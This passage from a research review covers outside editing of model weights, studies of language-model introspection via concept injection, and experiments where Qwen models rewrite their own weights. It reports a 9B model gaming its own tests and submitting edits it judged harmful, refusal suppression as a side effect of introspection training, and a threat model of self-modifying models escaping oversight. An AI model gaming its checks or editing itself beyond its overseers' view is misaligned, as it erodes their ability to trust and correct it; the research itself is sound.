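| None | About 9% |
| Every column, α = 1 | 33% |
| Every column, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| The 64 columns per layer that wrote most along u, α = 6 | 55% |

The random direction was a control, and its poor result shows that the improvement depended on u. The final edit changed 131,072 weights, about 0.016% of the model. It raised the MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1% and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21.0% to 62.3%. The share of MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93% to 33%.

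The announcement described this as a model reading and writing weights "natively", which several critics disputed. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that Astra worked from only the raw numbers on tiny networks, but needed Python and had to run the model to repair Qwen. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. Wang, Hsu and colleagues classify the edit as a special case of activation steering, an established technique that pushes hidden states in a chosen direction while a model runs.

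If the critics are right, the repair is less novel, but it is clearer what Astra needed to know. Astra learned what looping looks like inside the network by watching the network loop. Barry found that a simpler tool could learn the same thing. He used a basic detector of repeated text to label tokens as looping or productive, then used a standard optimisation method to find a small change that affects looping tokens and barely affects productive ones. His edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

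### One fault, several repairs

Other researchers soon repaired the same fault in other parts of the network. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude edited the output end of the network, which scores possible next tokens. It scaled down all the scores, which makes the choice of token more random. It also lowered the score of "Wait" and raised the score of the marker that ends the network's reasoning. The scaling alone raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 6.7% to 20.9%, so most of the gain came from the changes to the two tokens.

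In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Astra again but did not let it edit the parts that Claude had changed. Their most successful mathematics edit altered one column in the last layer. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained only the weights with the largest gradients on examples of the small model's own correct answers, without using a language model as editor.

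| Editor | Where most of the change was | Weights changed | MATH-500 after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, in the study by Takehi and colleagues | Layers 15 and 19 | 131,072 | 48.1% |
| Claude, in the study by Kundu | The output end | 6,144 | 58.1% |
| Astra, in the study by Hu and colleagues | One column of the last layer | 1,023 | 37.8% |
| Gradient training, in the study by Syed | The first three layers | 1,398 | 45.7% |

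The unedited model scores 7 or 8% in these tests. The scoring rules differ slightly, so the table can't be used to rank the editors. But the results extend the finding of Hase and colleagues from facts to a fault in reasoning, since an editor can repair the fault at either end of the network or in the middle.

Location matters more when the edit is small. Syed compared training chosen weights with training weights at random positions, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. The unedited model scored 15.4%. Training 1,398 chosen weights raised the score to 42.9%, while training the same number of random ones raised it only to 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, random positions worked as well as chosen ones. An editor who knows where to edit can therefore change far less of the network, which is valuable if large changes are more likely to break it.

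Knowing where to edit is still not enough. In three separate searches by Hu and colleagues, Astra settled on the same matrix in the last layer, but the edits raised the MATH-500 score by 29, 5 and 27 percentage points. The edit with the smallest gain changed about a thousand times as many weights as the best one.

Two good edits can also interfere with each other. In Syed's tests with the full token limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1%. Adding Syed's larger edit of 139,750 weights at full strength made the model stop reasoning too soon and lowered the score to 49.7%, but adding it at half strength instead raised the score to 62.2%. Yudkowsky feared such interactions between changes to the brain, but Syed could try several strengths and keep the best.

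### What the editors could not do

All these edits removed an obstacle to abilities the model already had. Syed found that the unedited model scores 41.0% if the user switches off its lengthy reasoning. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points to the MIT team's own control, Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Astra raised Gemma's MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

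The MIT result also came from a single run with the largest budget. In separate runs with 10 and 25 chances to test the small model, Astra reached only 12.3% and 14.1%. Kundu reports that Claude reached 51.4% with 10 chances, so the small budget was not the only reason for Astra's low scores.

Editors often misjudged whether an edit would help on new questions. Hu and colleagues had Astra edit two sizes of Qwen for seven kinds of task. One edit for scientific programming raised the smaller model's practice score from 11% to 50%, but the model still solved none of the test problems. An editor that does not know what a change will do needs to be willing to leave the network alone. Astra did this in 6 of the 16 searches, keeping the original weights because further tests did not confirm the initial gains.

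The worst edit in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) scored 99% on its intended task but left the network barely able to predict ordinary text. The model Gemini 4 Argon had edited a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 to perform a task about the last letter of a word, with no gate to confine the edit to that task. The network's perplexity rose from 4.8 to over 10,000. Anyone who tested only the task would have accepted the edit. The run reached its limit before the editor had finished, so Gemini might still have corrected the mistake.

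Language models can also seem to understand a network when they are only guessing. Kundu showed Claude the middle layers of three small networks and asked what language each had learned from. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, though only one of the three had learned from English. Like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, it apparently fell back on common assumptions. Claude did better when asked which of two models had learned to flatter its users. Given the weights and the vocabulary, it was right in all six runs, while Astra, given only the weights, never identified the right model.

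### Would cleaner neurons make editing safer?

Editing would be easier if each neuron had one identifiable job. Researchers have usually assumed that neurons mix unrelated concepts, so deleting one to remove an unwanted behavior might also damage something else. Two studies from late 2026 challenge this assumption. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic, reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

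Clean neurons would help with location and function. An editor could look for the neurons that mainly produce the unwanted behaviour, instead of trying hundreds of columns. But even if the 90% figure held for other networks, an edit to 64 neurons picked at random would have only about a 0.1% chance of avoiding every neuron with mixed functions. Even a neuron that contributes one concept at a time may contribute different concepts on different occasions, and deleting it would affect all of them.

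The consequences of an edit would still be hard to predict, as they were for Viking's engineers. An editor could know that a neuron responds to expressions of doubt without knowing how much the model's arithmetic depends on doubt, or whether other neurons would take over its role.

### Knowledge that belongs to the editor

Astra repaired the loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B using knowledge from recorded hidden states, practice scores and a few texts that Astra wrote. Qwen3.5-0.8B did not need to introspect or know anything about its loops. An editor needs knowledge of the system it changes, and this is self-knowledge only when the editor and the system are the same, as when a language model edits its own weights.

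Syed's method needed even less understanding. A gradient measures how a tiny change to each weight would affect the error on some examples, but it doesn't show what the weight does. Syed investigated how such an edit works only after making it. He found that an edit confined to four columns of weights in the first three layers acts much like a constant push on the hidden state, but he did not test whether the rest of the original edit works the same way. By Koch's definition the change was blind, even though it was based on good information about its likely effects.

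An outside editor also has an advantage over a person altering their own brain, because the edit leaves the editor's judgement intact. Astra was itself unchanged when it spent its last 17 runs testing the edit it had designed. It could also compare the edited model with the original and discard the edit if necessary.

But the system then depends on what its editor thinks to measure. Several of these edits suppressed signs of doubt. Claude lowered the score of "Wait", and the best mathematics edit by Hu and colleagues subtracted a direction that separates words such as "However" and "Maybe" from words such as "Therefore". Such words fill the loops, but they also occur where a model rechecks its work, so they may be part of how it notices errors. Syed's results hint at the possible harm. With the edit of 1,398 weights, the model finished 88% of its answers, and 52% of those were right. With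 Astra's edit, it finished only 68%, but 77% of those were right. The comparison is imperfect because a model that finishes more answers also finishes harder ones. Still, an editor who counted only finished answers would have chosen the edit that solved fewer problems.

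## How accurately language models report their own inner states

Astra had to run the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B and record its hidden states to repair its looping. A model that could accurately report its own hidden states would have an advantage in repairing itself. Language models readily describe their inner workings, but they learned to write from text in which people describe theirs, so a convincing description is weak evidence of accurate self-reporting.

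In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and explain how it had written it. Gemini said it had brainstormed, pictured a herd on the savanna, and made small changes after it had "read the poem aloud several times". It had no way of reading anything aloud. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating the way people talk about writing.

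### When does a self-report count as introspection?

Comșa and Shanahan accept a more modest case of introspection, in which a model estimates its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. The user's software chooses the temperature for each conversation, so the model cannot have learned the value in training. At a low temperature, an older Gemini model correctly inferred from its consistent, focused answers that its temperature was low. At a high temperature, it replied that it did not really have such a setting. Under their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and the state it describes helped to cause it. Here, the low temperature helped to cause the report by shaping the earlier text from which the model drew its estimate.

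Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that this would count reading a thermometer as introspection. A person who wakes up and is shown a temperature reading taken while they slept can correctly say that they have a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the reading. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less.

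Four GPT and Gemini models could not accurately report their own sampling temperature. They almost always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged the temperature behind their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither did better than guessing. Nisbett and Bellows had earlier made the same kind of comparison with people judging a job applicant.

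The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. Some philosophers think people know their own minds by applying to themselves the same reasoning they use to understand others, and the lightweight definition fits that view. An agent planning to edit itself could use an accurate report however the agent produced it. But if an outsider could produce the same report just as easily, the report is no reason to let the agent choose the edit.

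In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic counts a model's report of its own state as introspective only if the report is accurate, the state caused it, that influence did not pass through the model's earlier output, and the model represented the fact that it was in the state. Suppose someone stimulates the neurons that make a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because the stimulation made that word likely. The answer is true, and the state caused it, but the model need not have registered anything about itself before saying the word. Lindsey accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence that models represent their own states in this way.

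### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main method, *concept injection*, puts a known state into the model so that the experimenter can check the report against it.

1. Record the hidden states at one layer when the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words. The difference is a vector that represents bread.
2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
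3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before the question until the end of the answer, add the vector to the hidden states at that layer, multiplied by a chosen strength.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims a detection, identifies the concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the word. Another model does the grading.
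5. Run the same conversation without an injection to measure false alarms.

The order in step 4 matters because a model could otherwise notice the injection by reading its own strange output. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At low strengths the model usually detected nothing, and at high strengths the injected concept dominated its response. When "vegetables" was injected strongly, for example, the model answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best. Random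 vectors had to be much larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

The explanation in step 2 also helped a great deal. When Lindsey left it out and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

Another of his experiments resembles the card trick with the photographs. He replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he also injected a vector for "bread" into its hidden states from before the answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the answer had no such effect. The model's judgement therefore depended on a trace of what it had been about to say. This gives it real access to an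 earlier state, but an experimenter can fake the trace.

### Noticing a change and misnaming it

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often reported an injection without being able to name the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the concept was.

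Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect that something is unusual but arrive at the name of the injected concept by another route. Injecting a concept's vector makes the word for that concept more likely, so the models sometimes name it correctly anyway. To support this, they made the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, which improved naming much more than detection. They compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people respond to a real signal and then invent an explanation for it.

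Some of the detections are doubtful too. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it detected a feeling of having hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than either, so there is still an effect. But at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection.

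Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed the injected vector before asking the question, so any detection had to rely on what the model had stored from earlier in the conversation. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at first seemed to detect nothing, with a 0.3% probability of answering "yes" after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, those probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. They also found that a strong "yes" signal formed in the later layers before the last two or three layers suppressed it.

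These late layers held some information about the injected concept. Given a list of nine concepts and the most favourable prompt, readings from layer 62 of 64 picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object to this kind of evidence because the injection may have made a concept more likely without the model recognising it.

The accuracy of these reports depends on the prompt's wording, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use them. The same document that helped Qwen lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75% to 38%. Qwen also did better when the prompt falsely stated that researchers had changed its weights than when the prompt correctly described a change to its activations (84% against 70%). A "yes" from Qwen therefore doesn't show that it can identify what kind of change took place.

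### How a detection becomes a report

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. In the later layers they found *gates*, features that push the model towards answering "no" by default. Many weaker features in earlier layers respond to different kinds of disturbance, and together they reduce the gates' activity. Restoring the gates to their usual activity during an injection lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%.

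The ability to detect an injection comes from *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before this stage, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In OLMo, a model with public checkpoints from each stage, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Post-training also limits the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's hidden states that makes it refuse requests, the model reported far more injections.

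| Model | Reported an injection | Also named it correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 54% | 14% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 32% | 13% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Macar and colleagues) | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B without refusal | 64% | 24% | 7% |

The table does not rank the models, because its rows come from different strengths and grading rules, and Qwen's two figures come from different layers. All of these models are much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026. The two most capable models Lindsey tested did best, which suggests that newer ones might do better, but among the other models he tested, the results did not closely follow general ability.

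Training can also raise detection rates. Macar and colleagues trained a single always-active vector that improved detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that a model trained on 400 injected directions could almost perfectly distinguish injections of 100 new ones from trials without injections.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which they injected a concept at one of ten labelled words in the prompt, or nowhere, and asked the model to name the word or answer "none". Three small open models named the right word 44 to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. When nothing was injected, they answered "none" 63 to 89% of the time.

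One set of *attention heads*, the units that make up an attention layer, affected whether the model reported any position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When Zou and colleagues redirected those later heads to a different word, the models most often named that word instead. A fault in these few heads can therefore make a model report the wrong location even when it correctly reports that something has changed.

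### Introspection or a general alarm?

An injection might just make a model more likely to say "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this explained all of the apparent detection in the small model Llama-3.1-8B, because injection raised "yes" just as much for unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater. Lindsey had checked for this and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions, but his check could miss a shift if "yes" was very unlikely to begin with. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 150 for every question. The model will then usually say "yes" to a question where the odds started at 1 to 10, but will still nearly always say "no" to one where they started at 1 to 20,000.

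A replication on 14 open models compared these underlying odds and found that the average advantage for the introspective question was close to zero, though some models had a large one. The task with ten positions mostly avoids the problem, since a general leaning towards "yes" doesn't help a model choose the sixth word over the seventh.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that the models were reacting to anything strange. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without injecting anything into its hidden states. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

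Zou and colleagues count detecting an anomaly as introspective access, rather than an alternative to introspection, if the change is internal, the report depends on it, and the report is more than a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number passed a threshold, and the report would be right every time.

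A signal that something is wrong can be useful even if it doesn't represent the cause, as with a smoke alarm. But a self-editing model that can't distinguish a strange prompt from a change in its own network might edit its weights to fix a problem that would have gone away in the next conversation.

### Predicting behaviour and describing habits

Researchers have also asked models about their behaviour, which is closer to what a self-modifying model needs to know than a passing thought is. Lindsey describes a study in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did so more accurately than other models trained to make the same predictions about them.

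This looks like an advantage over an outside observer, but there are other explanations. In a separate study, Siyuan Song and colleagues found that models predict each other better the more similar they are, and that models predict themselves no better than this similarity would suggest. Singh and colleagues note that a model could also predict its behaviour by working through the situation and arriving at a response. Similarly, a person can predict their answer to a riddle by solving it, without learning how they solve riddles.

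Models can also describe habits they acquired in training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to have randomly generated preferences, such as how much weight to give each feature of an option. The models reported these weights accurately without seeing their own choices. General knowledge couldn't have revealed random weights, so this is some of the best evidence that a model can know something about what training did to it. As Singh and colleagues say, the models may still be recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happens.

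In some cases, a system without access to a model's inner states can predict facts about them as well as the model can. Researchers had calculated labels from a model's hidden states and shown that the model could learn to predict those labels from examples, which seemed to require access to the states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better on the same task. When the team made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

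### Models that try to change their own activations

Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' hidden states resembled the vector for the word more when they were asked to think about it, but there was usually some resemblance even when they were asked not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1, the resemblance disappeared by the final layer, so the thought had almost no effect on the output.

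When an instruction tells a model which word to represent, the model can follow it without access to its own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't tell the model the target. The design comes from experiments in which people learn to control their brain activity by watching a circle that grows when the activity moves in the right direction.

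The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score. It was not told that a classifier computed the score from its hidden states, measuring, for instance, how positive they were. In some sessions a more positive state earned a higher score, in others a more negative one did, and in others the scores were random. A model that could control its states would have shifted them in opposite directions in the first two kinds of session.

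Of 120 comparisons across four open models, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, but every effect was small. In the sentiment task, middle-layer states became more positive over time even when the scores were random. Aoki and colleagues conclude that these models do not reliably control a state they can identify only from within, though harder training or a stronger model might change that.

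Neither experiment involved self-modification, because the effects ended with the conversation. The models also had no tool for choosing a layer, direction and strength, unlike the outside editors of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

### What would these reports be worth to a model that edits itself?

Knowing that a concept is active is different from knowing which weights produce it. In the task by Zou and colleagues, the models that found the altered word identified only its position in the text. A language model applies the same weights to every token, so the position of a disturbance does not show which weights to change. Zhang and colleagues describe what current models have as "quasi-introspection" and find no evidence that any model has the access to its own parameters that complete self-modification would require.

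The detection rate also differs from the share of edits that are safe. If the hypothetical agent that makes 20 random edits to itself had an alarm that caught 20% of harmful edits, its chance of survival would rise only from 0.36 to 0.44.

Even the 20% detection rate would be a generous estimate of how often a model would notice a harmful edit to itself. Lindsey chose the layer and strength at which Opus 4.1 did best, and a harmful edit would not come at a strength chosen to make it easy to detect. An injected vector is also foreign to the network, whereas an edit to the weights changes the network's usual activity. The edit may also have changed the gates the model would need to report it.

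The link with refusal shows how this could happen. Removing Gemma's refusal direction made the model better at detecting injections. Macar and colleagues also describe work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and found that the training weakened the models' refusals. A model that edited itself to gain self-knowledge might lose a safeguard, and its improved reports about injected concepts would not reveal the loss.

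A model's self-descriptions can also fail to match what they describe. Lindsey mentions an earlier study of one model that seemed to use one mechanism to judge whether it had facts about a person or thing and a separate one to retrieve them. If so, the model might still judge that it had the facts after an edit deleted them.

Models' reports about their own habits look more useful. A model that correctly describes itself as risk-seeking has identified something to change. It could then look for the responsible weights with the same tools an outside editor would use, and tests could check the result.

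### Training models to explain their own mechanisms

In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li proposes training language models to acquire the self-knowledge they lack. Researchers would run experiments on a model's internals and teach the model to predict and explain the results. A user who doubted a medical diagnosis could then ask the model what had influenced the diagnosis, and the model might honestly answer that it had followed the user's own suggestion. Li requires the explanations to be accurate, to change when the behaviour changes, and to be better than another model could produce with the same resources.

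Early results support the last requirement for three kinds of explanation, particularly when training data is scarce. Li expects the advantage to extend further because a model already has access to its own computations, while an outside explainer has only what researchers give it. But she doubts that ordinary post-training will produce explanations that require localisation, such as which circuit was responsible.

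Training a model to explain itself may change its behaviour enough to make the explanations false, so researchers would have to keep repeating the experiments. A model might also learn shortcuts. Anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" in a question about Paris, so a correct answer there is not evidence of introspection.

Li also wants changes to a model's description of itself to change its behaviour. A user could ask the model to stop taking gender into account, and it would alter its internal procedure. Smith built a similar causal connection into 3-Lisp, and both carry the risk that a mistake in the description becomes a mistake in the system.

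One critic of this research calls its most extreme form *hyper-introspection*, the ability of a model to query its weights, activations and gradients, trace a mistake to its cause, and suggest or make a fix. The critic expects that such a model would understand itself better than its overseers do, so it could change in ways they wouldn't notice. If it also learned from rewards, and nothing kept its goals separate from the rest of the model, it might revise its view of itself partly to serve those goals. Using its self-reports to decide which versions to keep would make this worse, because it would favour models whose reports look good.

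One reply is that an opaque model is also hard to oversee, and that people need some way to learn what it is doing. The critic accepts that insight and self-editing are separate abilities and that one need not lead to the other, but expects the same companies to build both. Developers could keep them apart by letting a model read its weights but not edit them. That would be harder in the system Li describes, where a new self-description itself changes the model.

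## A language model that rewrites its own weights

Outside editors have repaired small networks, and some language models can detect that something inside them has changed. Fan and colleagues combined the two roles by giving a language model its own weights, its graded answers and a way to run itself, then asking it to improve at competition mathematics by rewriting the weights. The model had to decide which part to change, how to change it and whether to keep the result, so the study is a fairly direct test of the claim that safe self-modification needs self-knowledge.

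### How a session works

The study used four sizes of Qwen3.5, an open family of models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Before each session on its own weights, the model answered 256 practice problems and received the grades. At every turn it then wrote a few sentences of reasoning and took one action:

- run Python code that reads or overwrites weights
- answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both
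- record the hidden states that the weights produce on texts of its choice.

A session allowed 200 runs of code and 20 forward passes. A forward pass here means a whole request, which could cover up to 512 answers, rather than the usual single run of a network on one input.

The Python session blocked any code that computed gradients or ran an optimiser. It also blocked changes to the input layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors into predictions, as well as multiplying a whole weight matrix by one number. Some of these edits would act like changing the sampling temperature, which produced part of Claude's gain in Kundu's study, so blocking them removed an easy way to improve without any diagnosis.

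Models of all four sizes had the same help with the method. Their instructions were to study their failed answers, look for the components responsible, and keep an edit only if it helped on problems they had not used to choose it. They also had a ready-made function for weakening a chosen direction in a matrix, the operation Astra had used to reduce looping.

To judge an edit, a model could run a *paired test*, in which the original and edited weights answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Let dᵢ be the change in the share of right answers on problem i. Over m problems, the test reports the average change and its standard error:

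δ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − δ)² / (m(m − 1)) )

If the original weights solve a problem in one attempt out of three and the edited weights solve it in two out of three, dᵢ is 1/3. Pairing prevents either version from scoring higher just because it drew easier problems. Some noise remains, because the same weights and seed can still produce different answers.

### What the smaller models did

The models of all four sizes started with the same visible fault. Many of their answers hit the token limit, but nearly all the answers they finished were right.

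| Session | Code runs that failed | Hidden-state reads | Paired tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | 0 | Made no edit |
| 4B | 12% | 0 | 17 | Fell from 40–50% to 0% in its own tests, then withdrew the edit |
| 9B | 37% | 1 | 18 | Submitted an edit and fell from 47.5% to 0% on new problems |
| 27B, first session | 25% | 2 | 5 | Withdrew its edit |
| 27B, second session | 12% | 5 | 15 | Submitted an edit and rose from 57.2% to 58.3% on new problems |

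The 2B model had a plainly false self-model. It described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and changed none of its weights in 160 turns.

The 4B model ran plenty of tests but ignored the results. It added random noise to its weights and tried other guesses, such as halving the number of query heads in its linear-attention layers. The edited version solved nothing in any paired test, but the model kept adding edits until it had changed 240 tables of weights. It withdrew all the edits at the end, with one forward pass left.

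The 9B model also added random noise. It tested its edits only on problems it had already failed with its original weights, so the score could not drop and reveal the harm. It concluded that its changes "made things worse or had no effect" and submitted them anyway. On new problems, the edited model wrote garbled text until it ran out of tokens.

### How the 27B model chose an edit

In its first session, the 27B model noticed that it often kept generating after it had the answer. One attempt ended with the same four sentences repeating until the token limit. The model compared its hidden states during this loop and found that they nearly repeated every 32 tokens. It then took the difference between the looping answer and one finished answer as a direction, and removed half of the component along that direction from ten of its weight matrices.

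The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked itself, but not on a broader set of thirty, so the model decided to withdraw the edit. Its final message contained code to delete the edit, but the software running the session did not execute code in final messages, so the ten altered matrices stayed on disk. Fan and colleagues counted the session as a withdrawal, based on the model's stated decision. A system that automatically installed whatever was on disk would have installed an edit the model had correctly rejected.

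For the second session they lowered the limit from 16,384 tokens per answer to 4,096, which made tests quicker. About 80% of the model's answers now ran out of tokens, without looping, and 96% of those it finished were right. The model went through several steps:

1. It read its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, and found the largest differences in the late layers.
2. It weakened the direction of difference in layer 56 and then in layer 48. Most of its tests showed these edits doing harm.
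3. It guessed that the excessive length might begin earlier, and tried layer 8, where the difference was much smaller.
4. It averaged the layer-8 states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, took the direction from one average to the other, and removed 5% of it from the two matrices through which the layer writes its output.

The model did better with this last edit in all three tests. Over the 39 practice problems in those tests, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 new problems, with eight answers each and the full token limit, it rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. The second gain is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but small.

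The model's measurements were useful for identifying what kind of difference to look for, but misleading about where to edit. Its edits worked best far from the layers where the difference was largest. Researchers who edited facts from outside had the same problem when causal tracing didn't show which layer to change. The model may have guessed correctly about early layers, or it may simply have tried layers until one worked.

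### The largest gain was not a local one

Fan and colleagues changed the rules for a second set of sessions. They reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not read. If the model kept an edit, their software tested it once on 256 of these problems and showed the model the result. The model then chose to submit or withdraw. It could also test up to four edits side by side. Of the first eight sessions, five ended in withdrawal. In three of those, the model had rejected every edit it tried, and in the other two it gave up its edit after the test on the reserved problems.

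| Session | Edit | Gain in the reserved check | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Measured direction subtracted five times over in layer 63 | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 5 | Decay rate raised in layer 62 | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay rate lowered in 9 layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | +6.6 |

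The edit in session 2 acted on one layer, along a direction the model had measured in its hidden states. The edit in session 8 did better without localising anything within the network. It changed the time-step bias, which affects how fast the linear-attention layers' fixed-size memory of the text fades. According to the model, faster fading would stop its long reasoning from getting stuck. The share of its answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1% after the edit.

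To make this edit, the model needed to know roughly what one kind of setting does, but not which layers caused the trouble. Its explanation of the edit may also be wrong. Ling and colleagues studied a much smaller model, which made one of its best edits by changing how fast its first layer forgets. That edit helped raise its score on school mathematics from 11.8% to 61.0%, although it made the memory fade more slowly. The small model explained that it was undoing a mistaken scaling, but it was applying the same scaling again. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a successful edit "may have been found by search rather than by understanding", and the gain in session 8 could have come from either.

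The warning follows from the main result of that 2026 paper, which tested how well a language model can read the weights of small networks. The model mostly did local arithmetic and relied on prior expectations rather than tracing how information flows through the weights.

The reserved check also poorly predicted how good an edit was. Sessions 1 and 8 had the same result in the check, but one edit had almost no benefit and the other was the best of all. The check had a standard error of 1.2 points and used the shorter token limit, so it was better at catching a disastrous edit than at ranking two decent ones.

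Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use never fell over the eight sessions, rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and then 63.8%. But the edits did not build on one another, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Three edits with different scores can come in six orders, only one of which rises throughout. If session 8 had come before session 2, a worse edit would have replaced a better one.

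### A repair that also harmed healthy parts

Looping may have no single cause in the weights, so a model that fails to fix it may still be good at finding faults. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault at a known location. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal spread. The copy then solved none of the test problems. The researchers told the model only that some values in a copy of its weights were corrupted.

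The model first attributed the damage to the earliest layers after finding that the copy's hidden states grew enormously from the first layer to the last, but edits there did not help. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for any other. The model correctly identified the damaged matrix but also concluded that the corruption was "systematic across nearly all layers". Its final repair *clipped* weights in the damaged matrix and in 19 healthy ones, reducing any weight beyond 15 times the median to that limit.

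The researchers later applied the parts of this repair separately and tested each version on the same 200 problems.

| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0% |
| Repair to the named matrix only | 55.0% |
| Changes to the 19 healthy matrices only | 0.5% |
| Full repair | 33.0% |

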